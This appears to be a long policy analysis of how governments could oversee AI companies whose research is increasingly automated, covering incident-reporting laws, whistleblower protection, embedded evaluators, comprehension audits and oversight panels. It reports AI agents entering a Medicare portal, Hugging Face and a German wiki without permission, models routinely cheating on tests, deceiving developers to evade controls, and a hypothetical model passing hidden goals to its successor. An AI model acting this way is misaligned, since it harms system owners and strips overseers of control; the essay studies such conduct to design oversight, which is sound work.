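In 2026, a duty to bring in an outside reviewer at a speed-up of 1.5 would have begun by 14 August, because Anthropic's private estimate in its August report was just below 2. That was 88 days before the company said it had met its threshold. People relying on public documents would have known by late September that the duty applied, when the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, as Mowshowitz notes.

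Some duties can scale continuously with the acceleration factor instead of in steps. If an overseer reviews a company every 90 days at its old pace, it could divide 90 by the factor to set the new interval. A factor of 1.9 would mean a review every 47 days and a factor of 2 would mean one every 45, so the company would have little reason to dispute the difference. Across METR's confidence interval, the time between reviews would range from 60 days to 32.

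A regime can also combine different kinds of measure. An outside review might begin either when the acceleration factor reaches 1.5 or when agents gain permission to change training code without a person's approval. This would make it harder for a company to avoid the duty by adjusting one measure, and the change in permissions could provide a warning months before it affected any benchmark. Acting on either condition alone would cause more false alarms, so it suits less burdensome duties such as reviews. For Fist and colleagues' shift of staff and computing power, an overseer might reasonably want both conditions to be met.

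## Deciding what must be reported, to whom and how soon

A company may be the only one that knows it has crossed a threshold. Overseers of biology learn about some work from funding applications and DNA orders. AI development produces few such signals, so its overseers depend on what companies report. A reporting rule has to specify what triggers a report, who receives it, how soon it is due and how much of it the public sees.

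### What triggers a report

Lawmakers can choose among at least five triggers for AI development:

- An incident, such as an agent entering a computer system without permission. Incidents are concrete, but a report about one comes after the event.
- A capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. The report can come before any harm, provided the company tests for the ability and interprets the result fairly.
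- A training run above a certain size. A company knows how much computing power it is about to use, so this trigger works early and leaves little to argue about. It reveals almost nothing about what the model will be able to do.
- Internal deployment. This tells an overseer about models the public can't see, though a company that keeps updating a model may have no clear starting date to report.
- A level of automation, such as agents gaining permission to change training code without approval. This is closest to the worry about automated research and the hardest to define.

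The US government tried to make companies report on AI development even when nothing had gone wrong. In January 2024 it used the Defense Production Act to collect information privately from frontier developers, and that September it proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent. Fist and colleagues note that it never finalised the rule. State laws passed since then rely mainly on incident reports, together with regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

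### Rules in force and rules proposed

A comparison of the enacted laws by METR (2026) and the texts of two bills in the US House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), give this picture for early December 2026:

| Rule | Status | Deadline for incidents | Main recipient | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Summary of risk assessments every three months |
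| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | As in California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | As in California |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | European AI Office | Incidents at any stage, but a full model report only before a model goes on the market |
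| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | 72 hours | A new under secretary of commerce | Summary of risk assessments every three months |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill in committee | 7 days | Secretary of Commerce | No separate duty, but no exemption either |

The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state laws apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of their duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's law originally differed substantially from California's, but an amendment signed in March 2026 aligned the two, according to the privacy association IAPP.

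All three states use the same narrow definition of a reportable incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, from a bodily injury up to a billion dollars of damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the episode occurs outside a test designed to elicit deception and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". A company may not know whether an episode meets that last condition until it has investigated, yet one purpose of a report is to let someone else ask for an investigation.

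The summaries of internal use are more promising because they don't depend on anything going wrong, but the company decides most of what goes into them. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that California and New York ask for summaries, not the underlying test data, and that neither state has an independent way to verify them. Neither law defines which changes to a system require a new disclosure between quarters. Kwon and Casper describe the general problem as circular: "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel".

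It is less clear how the European rules apply to internal models. Kwon and Casper find that a company that puts an AI system into service for its own use probably falls under the Act, unless it built the system solely for scientific research. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which METR quotes, excludes models used for research before they go on the market. The Act may or may not cover a model that does only AI research inside the company that made it.

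The FRONTIER Act would fix part of the problem with the state definition. A company would have to report unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. The 72 hours would start once the company had enough facts to reasonably believe an incident had occurred, even if it was still investigating. A June 2026 draft, summarised by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, allowed 15 days. The bill's definitions don't explain what "loss of control" means, so companies and officials would have to settle that later.

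Only the AI Incident Reporting Act names the automation of AI research as a trigger for reporting. A developer would have seven days to report evidence that a model, "when unprompted", had shown it could materially accelerate or automate the development of advanced AI. The duty would apply if the developer knew or reasonably believed that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety. Fist and colleagues read the bill as covering models that a company uses only internally.

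The wording of this trigger should be more precise. Researchers give their agents instructions, so a company could argue that nothing its agents did was unprompted. On a looser reading, almost every new frontier model would qualify, and each company would send the Commerce Department the same announcement every two or three months. The reports would be much more useful if they had to include the company's estimate of the speed-up and how it arrived at the figure.

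### A possible federal override

Federal law may replace the state rules. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic AI risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of laws the clause targets. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on another draft that would override state AI laws. The accounting firm KPMG says some state laws may also face a challenge under Executive Order 14365.

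So far the state laws stand. The tracking service LegiScan lists both House bills, the *FRONTIER Act* and the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), as being with the Energy and Commerce Committee. Both will lapse unless they pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, though their sponsors could reintroduce them. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the midterm elections could lead to a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state rules.

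An override would need careful timing. The FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department up to 180 days to open its reporting channel. If the state duties ended on the day the president signed the bill, companies might have no duty to report most AI incidents to any US authority for half a year.

### The Medicare breach by its dates

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach publicly on 24 September, Australian time. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the model had reached non-public files, but Albanese said the government did not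 believe it had reached personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

The government therefore heard about the breach after 84 days and the public after 98. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the slow disclosure. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts also reveal delays within the government.

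The reporting deadlines run from the day a company learns of an incident, so whether any of the rules would have brought the news sooner depends on when OpenAI found out. The table gives the date each report would have been due if OpenAI had noticed the breach on the day it happened. It also gives the earliest date OpenAI could have discovered the breach for a report on 10 September to be on time. The table treats rules that were not yet in force as if they were.

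| Rule | Would it have covered the breach? | Due date if OpenAI noticed on 18 June | Earliest discovery date that makes 10 September punctual |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (15 days) | Probably not | 3 July | 26 August |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 (72 hours) | Probably not | 21 June | 7 September |
| EU code, for a serious cybersecurity breach (5 days) | Unclear | 23 June | 5 September |
| FRONTIER Act (72 hours) | Yes, if it counts as loss of control | 21 June | 7 September |
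| AI Incident Reporting Act (7 days) | Very likely | 25 June | 3 September |

SB 53 was the only US law in the table that was in force in June, and it probably didn't apply. The Medicare breach caused no known injury or large financial loss, so it would have had to qualify as deception that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that SB 53 covered another break-in by OpenAI agents, which affected the AI platform Hugging Face and became public in July. Fist and colleagues say that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose such an incident. California's quarterly summary might have mentioned the Medicare breach, but it covers risk assessments and need not list incidents. The first summary after the breach could have come as late as mid-September.

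The AI Incident Reporting Act fits the case best, because its triggers include a model trying to gain unauthorised access to systems. The bill would apply only if the model met thresholds that the Commerce Department has not yet written. It reached Congress on 25 June, the day the deadline it sets would have expired.

Even a report filed on time might not have reached Australia. The reports in the table would have gone to Sacramento, Albany, Springfield, Brussels or Washington, and none of these rules includes a general requirement to tell a system's owner that an agent has entered it. The FRONTIER Act would allow only officials with a specific need to know to see the reports. Arnold and Llerena say that some state laws limit the sharing of what companies report about internal use, while the EU AI Act lets European authorities share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements.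 A simpler remedy would be a duty to notify the affected organisation directly, by the deadline for notifying the regulator, so that it can check its own systems, which no regulator can do for it.

Counting the reporting deadline from discovery also rewards poor monitoring, because a company has no deadline until it notices an incident. Lawmakers can't sensibly require companies to report incidents nobody has noticed, but they can require each report to give the dates of both the incident and its discovery. The FRONTIER Act calls for the date of the incident, and the AI Incident Reporting Act calls for the date of discovery. With both dates, an overseer could see whether a company was slow to discover an incident or slow to report it.

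### Should companies have to report how automated they are?

The public knows about the steep rise in AI's share of Anthropic's research work because Anthropic chose to publish it. Incident reports would not have revealed the rise, since nothing had gone wrong.

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) argues that governments should require frontier companies to report four indicators: how far AI has automated their research, how fast AI is progressing, how they divide their research spending, and whether and how they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. Its co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, so the idea has some support inside the companies that would have to report.

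Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, want much of the same information but would not compel companies to disclose it. This includes how often people review each type of task, how much computing power goes to AI-designed experiments, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. They want employees and industry bodies to press companies to publish these figures. Legal mandates would cover only how companies manage the risks, including their safety frameworks, incidents, whistleblower protections, and the documents that describe how a model should behave.

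Fist and colleagues don't argue at length against compulsory metrics, but they think any new policy should avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, or putting cautious companies at a disadvantage. Restraint also makes sense because companies can game the measures, and a legal definition of "work led by AI" written in 2027 could be out of date a year later.

Voluntary reporting penalises candour. Arnold and Llerena observe that companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. Voluntary reporting also lets companies choose which figures to publish. Anthropic reports the share of work that AI leads and OpenAI reports agent workdays, so their figures are not comparable. The need for secrecy does not always justify leaving figures out. Fist and colleagues think the commercial and geopolitical concerns about disclosure are manageable,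 because most leading companies in the US and China probably already understand the general technical trends.

The two positions are closer than they first appear. Fist and colleagues mostly discuss publishing the figures, but a government could require companies to report them confidentially. They also think the AI Incident Reporting Act would be effective, even though it would require a company to report a model that materially accelerates AI research. If a company must report that its research has sped up, there seems little reason not to require it to say by how much.

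A first mandate could therefore be confidential and limited to facts that a company can record without solving any measurement problem, such as how it divides its computing power, what its agents may do without approval, and which major research decisions AI took part in. The law would have to specify those records, because Arnold and Llerena warn that if companies only had to hand over whatever assessments they had made, they could reduce their duties by assessing less. Companies could include estimates of the acceleration factor in the same report, with the method attached and no penalty for an honest mistake.

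### Too many reports for one agency

A narrow reporting trigger misses incidents such as the Medicare breach, but a broad one can overwhelm the receiving agency with reports. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover a model's attempts to get around safeguards, deceive its operators or evade oversight, except in some tests designed to elicit such behaviour. These attempts are common. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks.

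Suppose that a company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day and one task in 10,000 includes an attempt of this kind. The company would have to send the Commerce Department ten reports a day, or 3,650 a year. The bill also requires the Secretary of Commerce to inform ten congressional leaders of every report within 30 days, which would mean 36,500 notices a year about one company. After a few hundred reports of agents opening folders they shouldn't have, an official may read the next one less carefully.

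Requiring reports only of disasters would solve this problem but lose most of the benefit of reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a 2025 review of nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, considers how mandatory thresholds, voluntary channels and reports of near misses can work together. The AI Incident Reporting Act usefully defines a near miss as an event in which serious harm was reasonably likely and only luck or another circumstance unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented it. This definition excludes the many cases in which a safeguard worked as intended.

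Arnold and Llerena suggest sorting reports by urgency. For the most serious incidents, a company would send a short notice at once and a full account after dealing with them. It could report less urgent events periodically, in anonymous or combined form, and the agency could drop types of event that it already understood well. In the illustration, nearly all of the 3,650 reports would become a quarterly table of counts by type, and officials could ask for the full record of any case or of a random sample. The European code already requires companies to send updates on unresolved incidents at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving them.

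Someone with technical knowledge still has to read the reports. Arnold and Llerena worry that reports will sit in state agencies that have little authority to act on them. Fist and colleagues want at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the government has since renamed, and note their institute's earlier proposal for a staff of 184. Without people to analyse the reports, a shorter deadline would not lead to an earlier response.

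Companies will also report more freely if a report can't be used against them. The AI Incident Reporting Act would bar governments from using reports to regulate or penalise the company that sent them, although officials could still use them to respond to a danger. This protection makes sense for near misses. But if it also covered evidence that research is speeding up, officials could learn that a company had crossed a threshold and be unable to use the report to impose the duties that crossing it was meant to trigger.

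### Protecting employees who speak up

If a company does not disclose an incident, its employees may be the only people who know about it. California has no routine way to discover that a report is missing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed an incident in which its agents had taken over a German wiki, but only after Reuters had reported it. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that unnamed employees said they had known about the incident for weeks.

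The protection an employee gets varies a good deal:

- SB 53 protects California staff who assess or manage risk if they reasonably believe that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. They can go to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or certain managers and colleagues. All other California employees have protection when they report a breach of the law, including SB 53 itself.
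- New York's RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protection, according to Kwon and Casper. IAPP lists California's whistleblower provisions among the remaining differences between the two laws.
- Illinois copies California's protections and adds a ban on retaliation against anyone who discloses a violation in good faith. METR notes that this provision names no recipient, so it may protect someone who goes to the press.
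- In Europe, staff with contracts under EU law have enforceable protection under the Whistleblowing Directive, and the European AI Office runs an online tool for tips.

These protections have the same weakness as the reporting duties. If the law doesn't require a company to report an incident, an employee who discloses it is not exposing a violation. In California, the employee would then be protected only if they worked in risk management and believed that the incident pointed to a catastrophic danger. An engineer who learned in June that an agent had entered a foreign government's statistics portal might well have had neither kind of protection.

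According to Fist and colleagues, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, would strengthen protection for people who raise concerns about AI security vulnerabilities, dangers to public safety or violations of the law. Widening the definition of a reportable incident would also help whistleblowers, because an employee who revealed that the company had concealed such an incident would then be reporting a breach of the law.

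## Giving outside evaluators continuing access to AI companies

Some problems go unreported because nobody inside the company has noticed them. An embedded evaluator could look for these problems. This is an outside assessor who works inside the company, with continuing access to its staff, data and models. In most outside testing today, assessors get only a nearly finished model for a few weeks before its release.

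### Why a test before release comes too late

Testing a model before release helps to decide whether the public should have it, but the company's own staff may have been using it for months by then. Suppose staff start using a new model on 1 March, and the company plans to share it with outside partners on 1 June. If government testers get access 30 days before that, they start on 2 May, when the model has already been doing research for 62 days. If research is moving at twice its old pace, those 62 days produce about as much progress as four months did before. By then the company may be well on the way to building its next model with the help of one that nobody outside the company has tested.

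A bad result might not change much either, because the company could postpone the release and keep using the model internally. If it never planned to release the model, there would be no test. But unreleased models can already do damage. Bodkin and colleagues note that recent high-profile incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involved models the companies had not released to the public.

Testing a model also reveals little about how the company made it. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, covers access to AI systems, data and documentation. Bodkin and colleagues point out that it doesn't require access to the underlying code, the development process or the people involved. An evaluator who meets the standard could find that a model writes excellent training code but not find out whether anyone at the company reads that code.

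### Early access for the US government

The US government has been expanding this kind of testing. In May 2026 it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An executive order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to design a voluntary early-access programme. Developers would be able to give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners". The government and the developer would choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

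The programme is designed for cybersecurity. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using classified tests of their hacking ability. A model that was very good at AI research but no better at hacking than its predecessor might not qualify. The order doesn't mention models that a company uses only internally, and it rules out using the programme to create a mandatory licence. Fist and colleagues note that 30 days of early access is useful for finding and fixing software flaws before attackers can exploit them, but the programme wasn't meant to show how a company does its research.

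PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that an earlier draft proposed 90 days, and quotes a consultant as saying that President Trump put off signing it after industry objected. In the example above, a 90-day window would have opened on 3 March, two days after staff started using the model. The longer window would have made the programme much more useful for overseeing research, even though that was not its purpose.

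*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House completed the programme's framework in August and that only selected companies know its details. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress needs to see the framework while writing its own rules. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since a company could train a model to do well on tests it had seen, but that is not a reason to withhold the rules about who gets access and when.

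### British testing by agreement

Britain's AISI has more experience of testing AI models before release than any other state body, and has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way. However, AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Giving it that power would take legislation.

In September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days. That is more than half of a 30-day testing window, and if research moved at twice its old pace, those 17 days would contain 34 days' worth of progress. The episode also showed that a company's goodwill doesn't guarantee access if its own government objects.

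Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to do more than test models before release, such as helping British assurance firms become trusted providers. AISI already publishes Inspect, a free set of evaluation tools that other national institutes and independent evaluators use. Common tools would make it easier to compare results from different companies, but they wouldn't give evaluators access to a company that refused it.

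### What an embedded evaluator would do

OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to giving independent evaluators access like that of employees, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Anthropic has also called for governments to require such access. How useful the access is will depend on its terms.

To follow the research, an evaluator would need to see the code, the plans for coming experiments, and how the company divides its computing power among them. Bodkin and colleagues also propose that the company alert evaluators before important decisions, such as starting a large training run or letting staff use a new model. The evaluator could then raise a concern before the new model had done any research. Evaluators would also need to interview staff, because written procedures may differ from what people do. Brundage and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of thoroughness for AI audits. From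 the second level up, auditors have deep access for months and can interview staff.

An evaluator could report both at these decision points and at regular intervals, which would shorten as research sped up. It shouldn't wait for the next report to share urgent findings.

The full report should go to the company's leaders and to a government body, with a shorter version for the public. The company has a fair claim to remove trade secrets from the public version, but a much weaker one for the government's copy, because then no outsider except the evaluator could check the reasoning. Every public report should at least disclose, as METR's October assessment did, where the company redacted it and whether the conclusions depend on the missing material.

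Payment is harder to arrange because an evaluator who depends on a company's fees has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Refusing payment doesn't solve this, because an unpaid evaluator still needs the company's permission to come back. Bodkin and colleagues consider mandatory audits by an auditor the company can't choose a strong protection against this dependence. Companies could, for instance, pay into a common fund and let a public body assign the evaluators.

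Everyone should also agree in advance on what happens after a bad finding. Otherwise the company could promise to look into the problem and then change nothing. The agreement could at least require the company to reply in writing by a fixed date and to tell the government if it rejects the finding. For the most serious problems, it could require the company to stop using the model for research until the evaluator confirms a fix.

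### The White House Accord and its deadlines

The White House Accord of September 2026 provides for outside auditors. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described several layers of checks, from internal risk reviews to outside auditors and evaluators, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Each company's board would then independently review the auditors' reports.

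The Accord set no dates at first. In December the six signatories and the administration's AI task force agreed on a timetable, which Stan (2026) describes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review whether it is complying.

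The last deadline comes only about four months after the companies signed, which is fast by government standards. But the order of the dates is odd, because the companies have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due and so may choose an auditor without knowing exactly what needs auditing. Because the standards are internal, each company could also be judged against rules it wrote. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

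The commitments are voluntary but leave room for later legislation. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes a description of them as "morally binding". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai heads Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, and so has a commercial interest in the answer. The question is still a good one, because "outside auditor" could mean anything from a team with access to the code to a firm that checks paperwork.

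OpenAI and Anthropic hold certificates from Schellman under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Bodkin and colleagues explain that audits under this standard check whether a company has management processes, not whether its staff understand their work. Such a certificate can show that a company has a procedure for approving changes to its training code, but it wouldn't reveal that the person approving the changes had stopped reading them.

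### Testing whether staff understand the research

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test whether the people responsible for a piece of research understood it when they approved it. These audits would be similar to the oral examination for a doctorate.

The auditors first spend about two weeks learning how the company works. They then follow its research and choose what to audit, partly at random and partly by looking for warning signs, such as a team that approves far more code than it used to but comments on less of it. They read the code, experimental results and records of decisions without telling the team. They call a meeting only after this, with too little notice for the team to learn what it should already know.

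The meeting might last up to 90 minutes. Staff explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and what they changed as they worked. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or answer questions. They must also say if they learned something only after approving the work. The auditors can use AI to prepare, but they must base their judgement on their own understanding.

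Staff need to understand the design, the software and the research process thoroughly, and to know the results well. They don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since no one in the industry fully can. Each question needs only one team member who can answer it adequately.

| Result | When auditors give it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Someone can answer adequately on every aspect examined | Optional recommendations |
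| Conditional pass | The gap is in a less important area, or arose because someone left | A deadline for fixing it and a follow-up check |
| Failure | There is one critical gap, or a pattern of weak answers in an important area | A pause on releasing anything that depends on the work, including for internal use |
| Unable to assess | The meeting doesn't take place in time | The same restrictions until it does |

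A team that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to withdraw the affected releases. The team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. Individuals face no punishment for a poor result, which gives them less reason to bluff.

A team can understand its work without having shown good judgement. In one of the paper's two invented examples, a team took a shortcut to meet a deadline but passed because it could explain the shortcut and what it had put off. In the other, a team described its design well but failed when a follow-up question exposed something it didn't understand.

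Evidence from public software projects suggests the worry is reasonable. Bodkin and colleagues examined code changes in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Over the same period, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Very roughly, reviewers seem to be writing as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code. However, comments are an imperfect measure of attention, and AI companies may review their private code differently.

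No frontier developer has tried these audits. In the proposed pilot, two full-time auditors would carry out 22 of them over about three months. This would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and about 150 hours of the company's, less than a third of one employee's working time over the same period. One aim is to see whether two auditors who grade separately agree at least 90% of the time. Failing an audit during the pilot would not restrict the company's work. If nearly everyone did well, the pilot couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too easy.

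The proposal has some deeper weaknesses:

- The audit leaves out the reasons for a model's behaviour. A model that secretly passed unwanted goals to its successor would be taking advantage of the very thing that nobody has to explain.
- When an expert leaves, the remaining staff have about two months to rebuild their understanding of an important system. At the current rate of releases, that could be long enough for the company to build most of its next model using a system that nobody there understands.
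- The company's own research and engineering leaders would enforce the pause. Auditors would monitor whether they did, but without a law they couldn't make them.
- A secret project could escape the audits, though it would be hard to hide one that used a lot of computing power.

Even so, the audits would let overseers check human understanding directly, without anyone having to estimate how fast the research is moving. The pilot would take too little of a company's time for the burden to be a good reason to refuse.

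### Giving an outside panel the power to keep work stopped

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposes a process that deals more directly with who acts on a bad finding. Under this process, which Ginns and colleagues describe, staff sort the expected actions by risk before AI systems start a research project. Routine work then goes ahead at full speed. For anything harder to reverse, such as changing how the company trains its next model or the tests it will use to judge that model, someone has to make a written case and get a person's approval. Creating a successor model, or promoting one to take over the research, always needs human approval.

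An independent panel outside the company oversees this. It answers to a government body and can contact that body without the company board's permission. If the system of checks halts a project, only a panel member can let it restart, so executives facing a deadline can't overrule the halt. The plan also includes internal and external auditors, protected channels for whistleblowers and a new government body to support the arrangement.

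The outside panel is the most valuable part. Under the Accord, auditors' reports go to the company's board, whose members have a duty to the company and may worry about falling behind a rival. A panel that answers to government has less reason to share that worry.

Sorting work by risk is more vulnerable to abuse, because staff want their projects to move quickly and so have a reason to call an action routine. The panel could counter this by checking a random sample of the work labeled routine and requiring teams that misclassify too much of it to seek approval more often.

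Human approval of each successor would be easy to manage at the current pace. A company that produces a new model every two or three months would need four to six approvals a year. If new models arrived every week, the approvers would have time to do little more than skim a summary and agree. The rule could prevent this by setting a minimum time for each review, or by requiring the team to have passed a recent comprehension audit.

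The panel would also have to respond quickly. If a harmless action triggered a halt on a Friday evening and nobody was available until Monday, the company could lose a weekend of expensive computing time. After a few such weekends, the panel would come under pressure to let everything through. It would need someone on call at all hours with the technical skill to judge the problem.

Ginns and colleagues tested the structure against five hypothetical incidents, based on things AI systems have done in real experiments, and found that it would have stopped three of the incidents before they took effect. This is a useful check on the design, but the researchers judged the result themselves, and nobody has tried the structure in a working company. The proposal also depends on companies agreeing to take part or a law requiring them to.

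### Finding enough qualified auditors

The market for independent AI auditors is new and small, and few firms have the technical expertise to assess a frontier developer. Auditors also have few potential clients, so losing one could seriously harm an auditing firm. Bodkin and colleagues doubt that auditors in this position will feel free to report failures.

Comprehension audits would not require many people. At the pilot's rate, two auditors could do 22 a quarter. Two at each of the Accord's six signatories would make 12 auditors, who could do 528 audits a year. Doubling the staff to allow for holidays, training and rotation would bring the total to 24. An embedded evaluator's other work, such as measuring acceleration or reviewing safety tests, would take more people.

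Qualified evaluators who don't already work for the companies are hard to find. An evaluator has to know as much about the subject as the researchers do, so any of these companies might want to hire them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has attracted strong technical staff despite paying less than the private sector, which suggests that pay isn't all these people care about. But evaluators who hope to get a job at the company they are evaluating may judge it too leniently.

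Fist and colleagues propose giving CAISI, the US testing centre, $84 million a year and a staff of 184, which comes to about $457,000 per person for salaries, computing and everything else. They also want the centre to have the power to advise senior officials and frontier companies directly. A centre that size could spare 24 people for embedded work if it managed to hire them. It could also assess private auditors, which would partly answer Desai's question. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Britain's national accreditation service could certify assurance firms that meet requirements AISI helps to write.

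Lowering the hiring standard would fill the posts sooner. Checking that a company keeps proper records and reports incidents on time doesn't require an expert in training AI models. Regulators could give such work to ordinary auditors and save the few experts for judging the research itself.

### Capture, leaks and withdrawn access

Evaluators who spend a year inside a company may come to share its views, a problem known as capture. They eat lunch with its researchers, admire their work, and may find it awkward to write a report that delays that work. Replacing evaluators regularly helps. If each one needs two weeks to learn how the company works, this preparation would take about 4% of their time with yearly replacement and about 15% with replacement every three months. Evaluators who stayed only three months might also leave just as they were starting to notice what was missing.

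Companies could instead use their own auditors, who would pose less of a security risk. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that independence is a bigger concern with internal auditors, and that deeper technical access improves an audit but increases the risk of leaks. Internal auditors are a sensible addition, especially for frequent checks, but they can't replace outsiders because they work for the executives whose decisions they may need to criticise.

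Companies have legitimate reasons to worry that outside evaluators will leak their secrets. If a rival learned how a company had sped up its research, the rival could speed up its own, adding to the danger that oversight is meant to reduce. An evaluator who goes from one company to its competitor might accidentally pass on an idea. But companies already trust many employees with these secrets, some of whom leave for competitors. Adding two or three evaluators needn't increase the risk much if they use the company's computers, take no copies, and wait some months before working with a rival. Officials could read the most sensitive parts of a report on the company's premises, so that government files don't become a target for spies.

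Withdrawal of access is the most serious of these problems, because the threat of it can affect an evaluator's judgement even if the company never carries it out. Companies could reduce the threat by signing fixed-term contracts that require long notice and don't allow them to end the contract over a critical report. Evaluators could also have the right to announce publicly when a company refuses a request or narrows the agreed work. A company that refused would then lose some trust, though one with a serious problem to hide might refuse anyway.

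Only a law can make access compulsory, and the government that passes it must be able to enforce it against the company. Britain could give AISI the power to demand access to a model, but it would have trouble enforcing that power against a company in San Francisco if the US government had told the company to refuse.

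## Checking AI-designed biology before it is made

Overseers of biology depend less on this kind of access, because a design usually has no effect until someone gets funding, orders DNA and books laboratory time. At each step, others can ask questions about the work.

Suppose a university team with a federal grant wants to redesign a virus so that it carries a treatment into diseased cells but not healthy ones. An AI design tool proposes several hundred versions. The team picks twenty, orders the DNA and has a cloud laboratory test them, and the results go back to the design tool for the next batch. A start-up has the same idea, tools and level of expertise, but is funded entirely by private investors. The table shows the checks each would face in the US once the two biology policies of 2026 are fully in force.

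| Step | University team | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading an open-source design tool | None | None |
| Using a design tool that a company hosts | The company's own rules | The company's own rules |
| Designing on a computer | Almost none | None |
| Planning to make a risky design | Review by the university and a federal body | Encouragement to review itself |
| Ordering DNA | Must use a supplier that screens orders | May use any supplier |
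| Making DNA on a new machine of its own | The machine needs permission for each job | No such duty |
| Testing in a cloud laboratory | The operator's rules and the terms of the grant | The operator's rules |

Both would also have to register with the Federal Select Agent Program if they worked with a pathogen on its list. Otherwise, the law would not require any check on the start-up's work between idea and experiment.

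### Access to the design tool

Under managed access, a developer runs a design tool on its own computers, and approved users send requests and receive results without getting a copy of the model. The developer can verify users' identities, limit the riskiest functions to people with a good reason to use them, record requests and close accounts. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a survey for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), reports that OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, through such a programme in April 2026, with the drug companies Amgen and Moderna among the first users.

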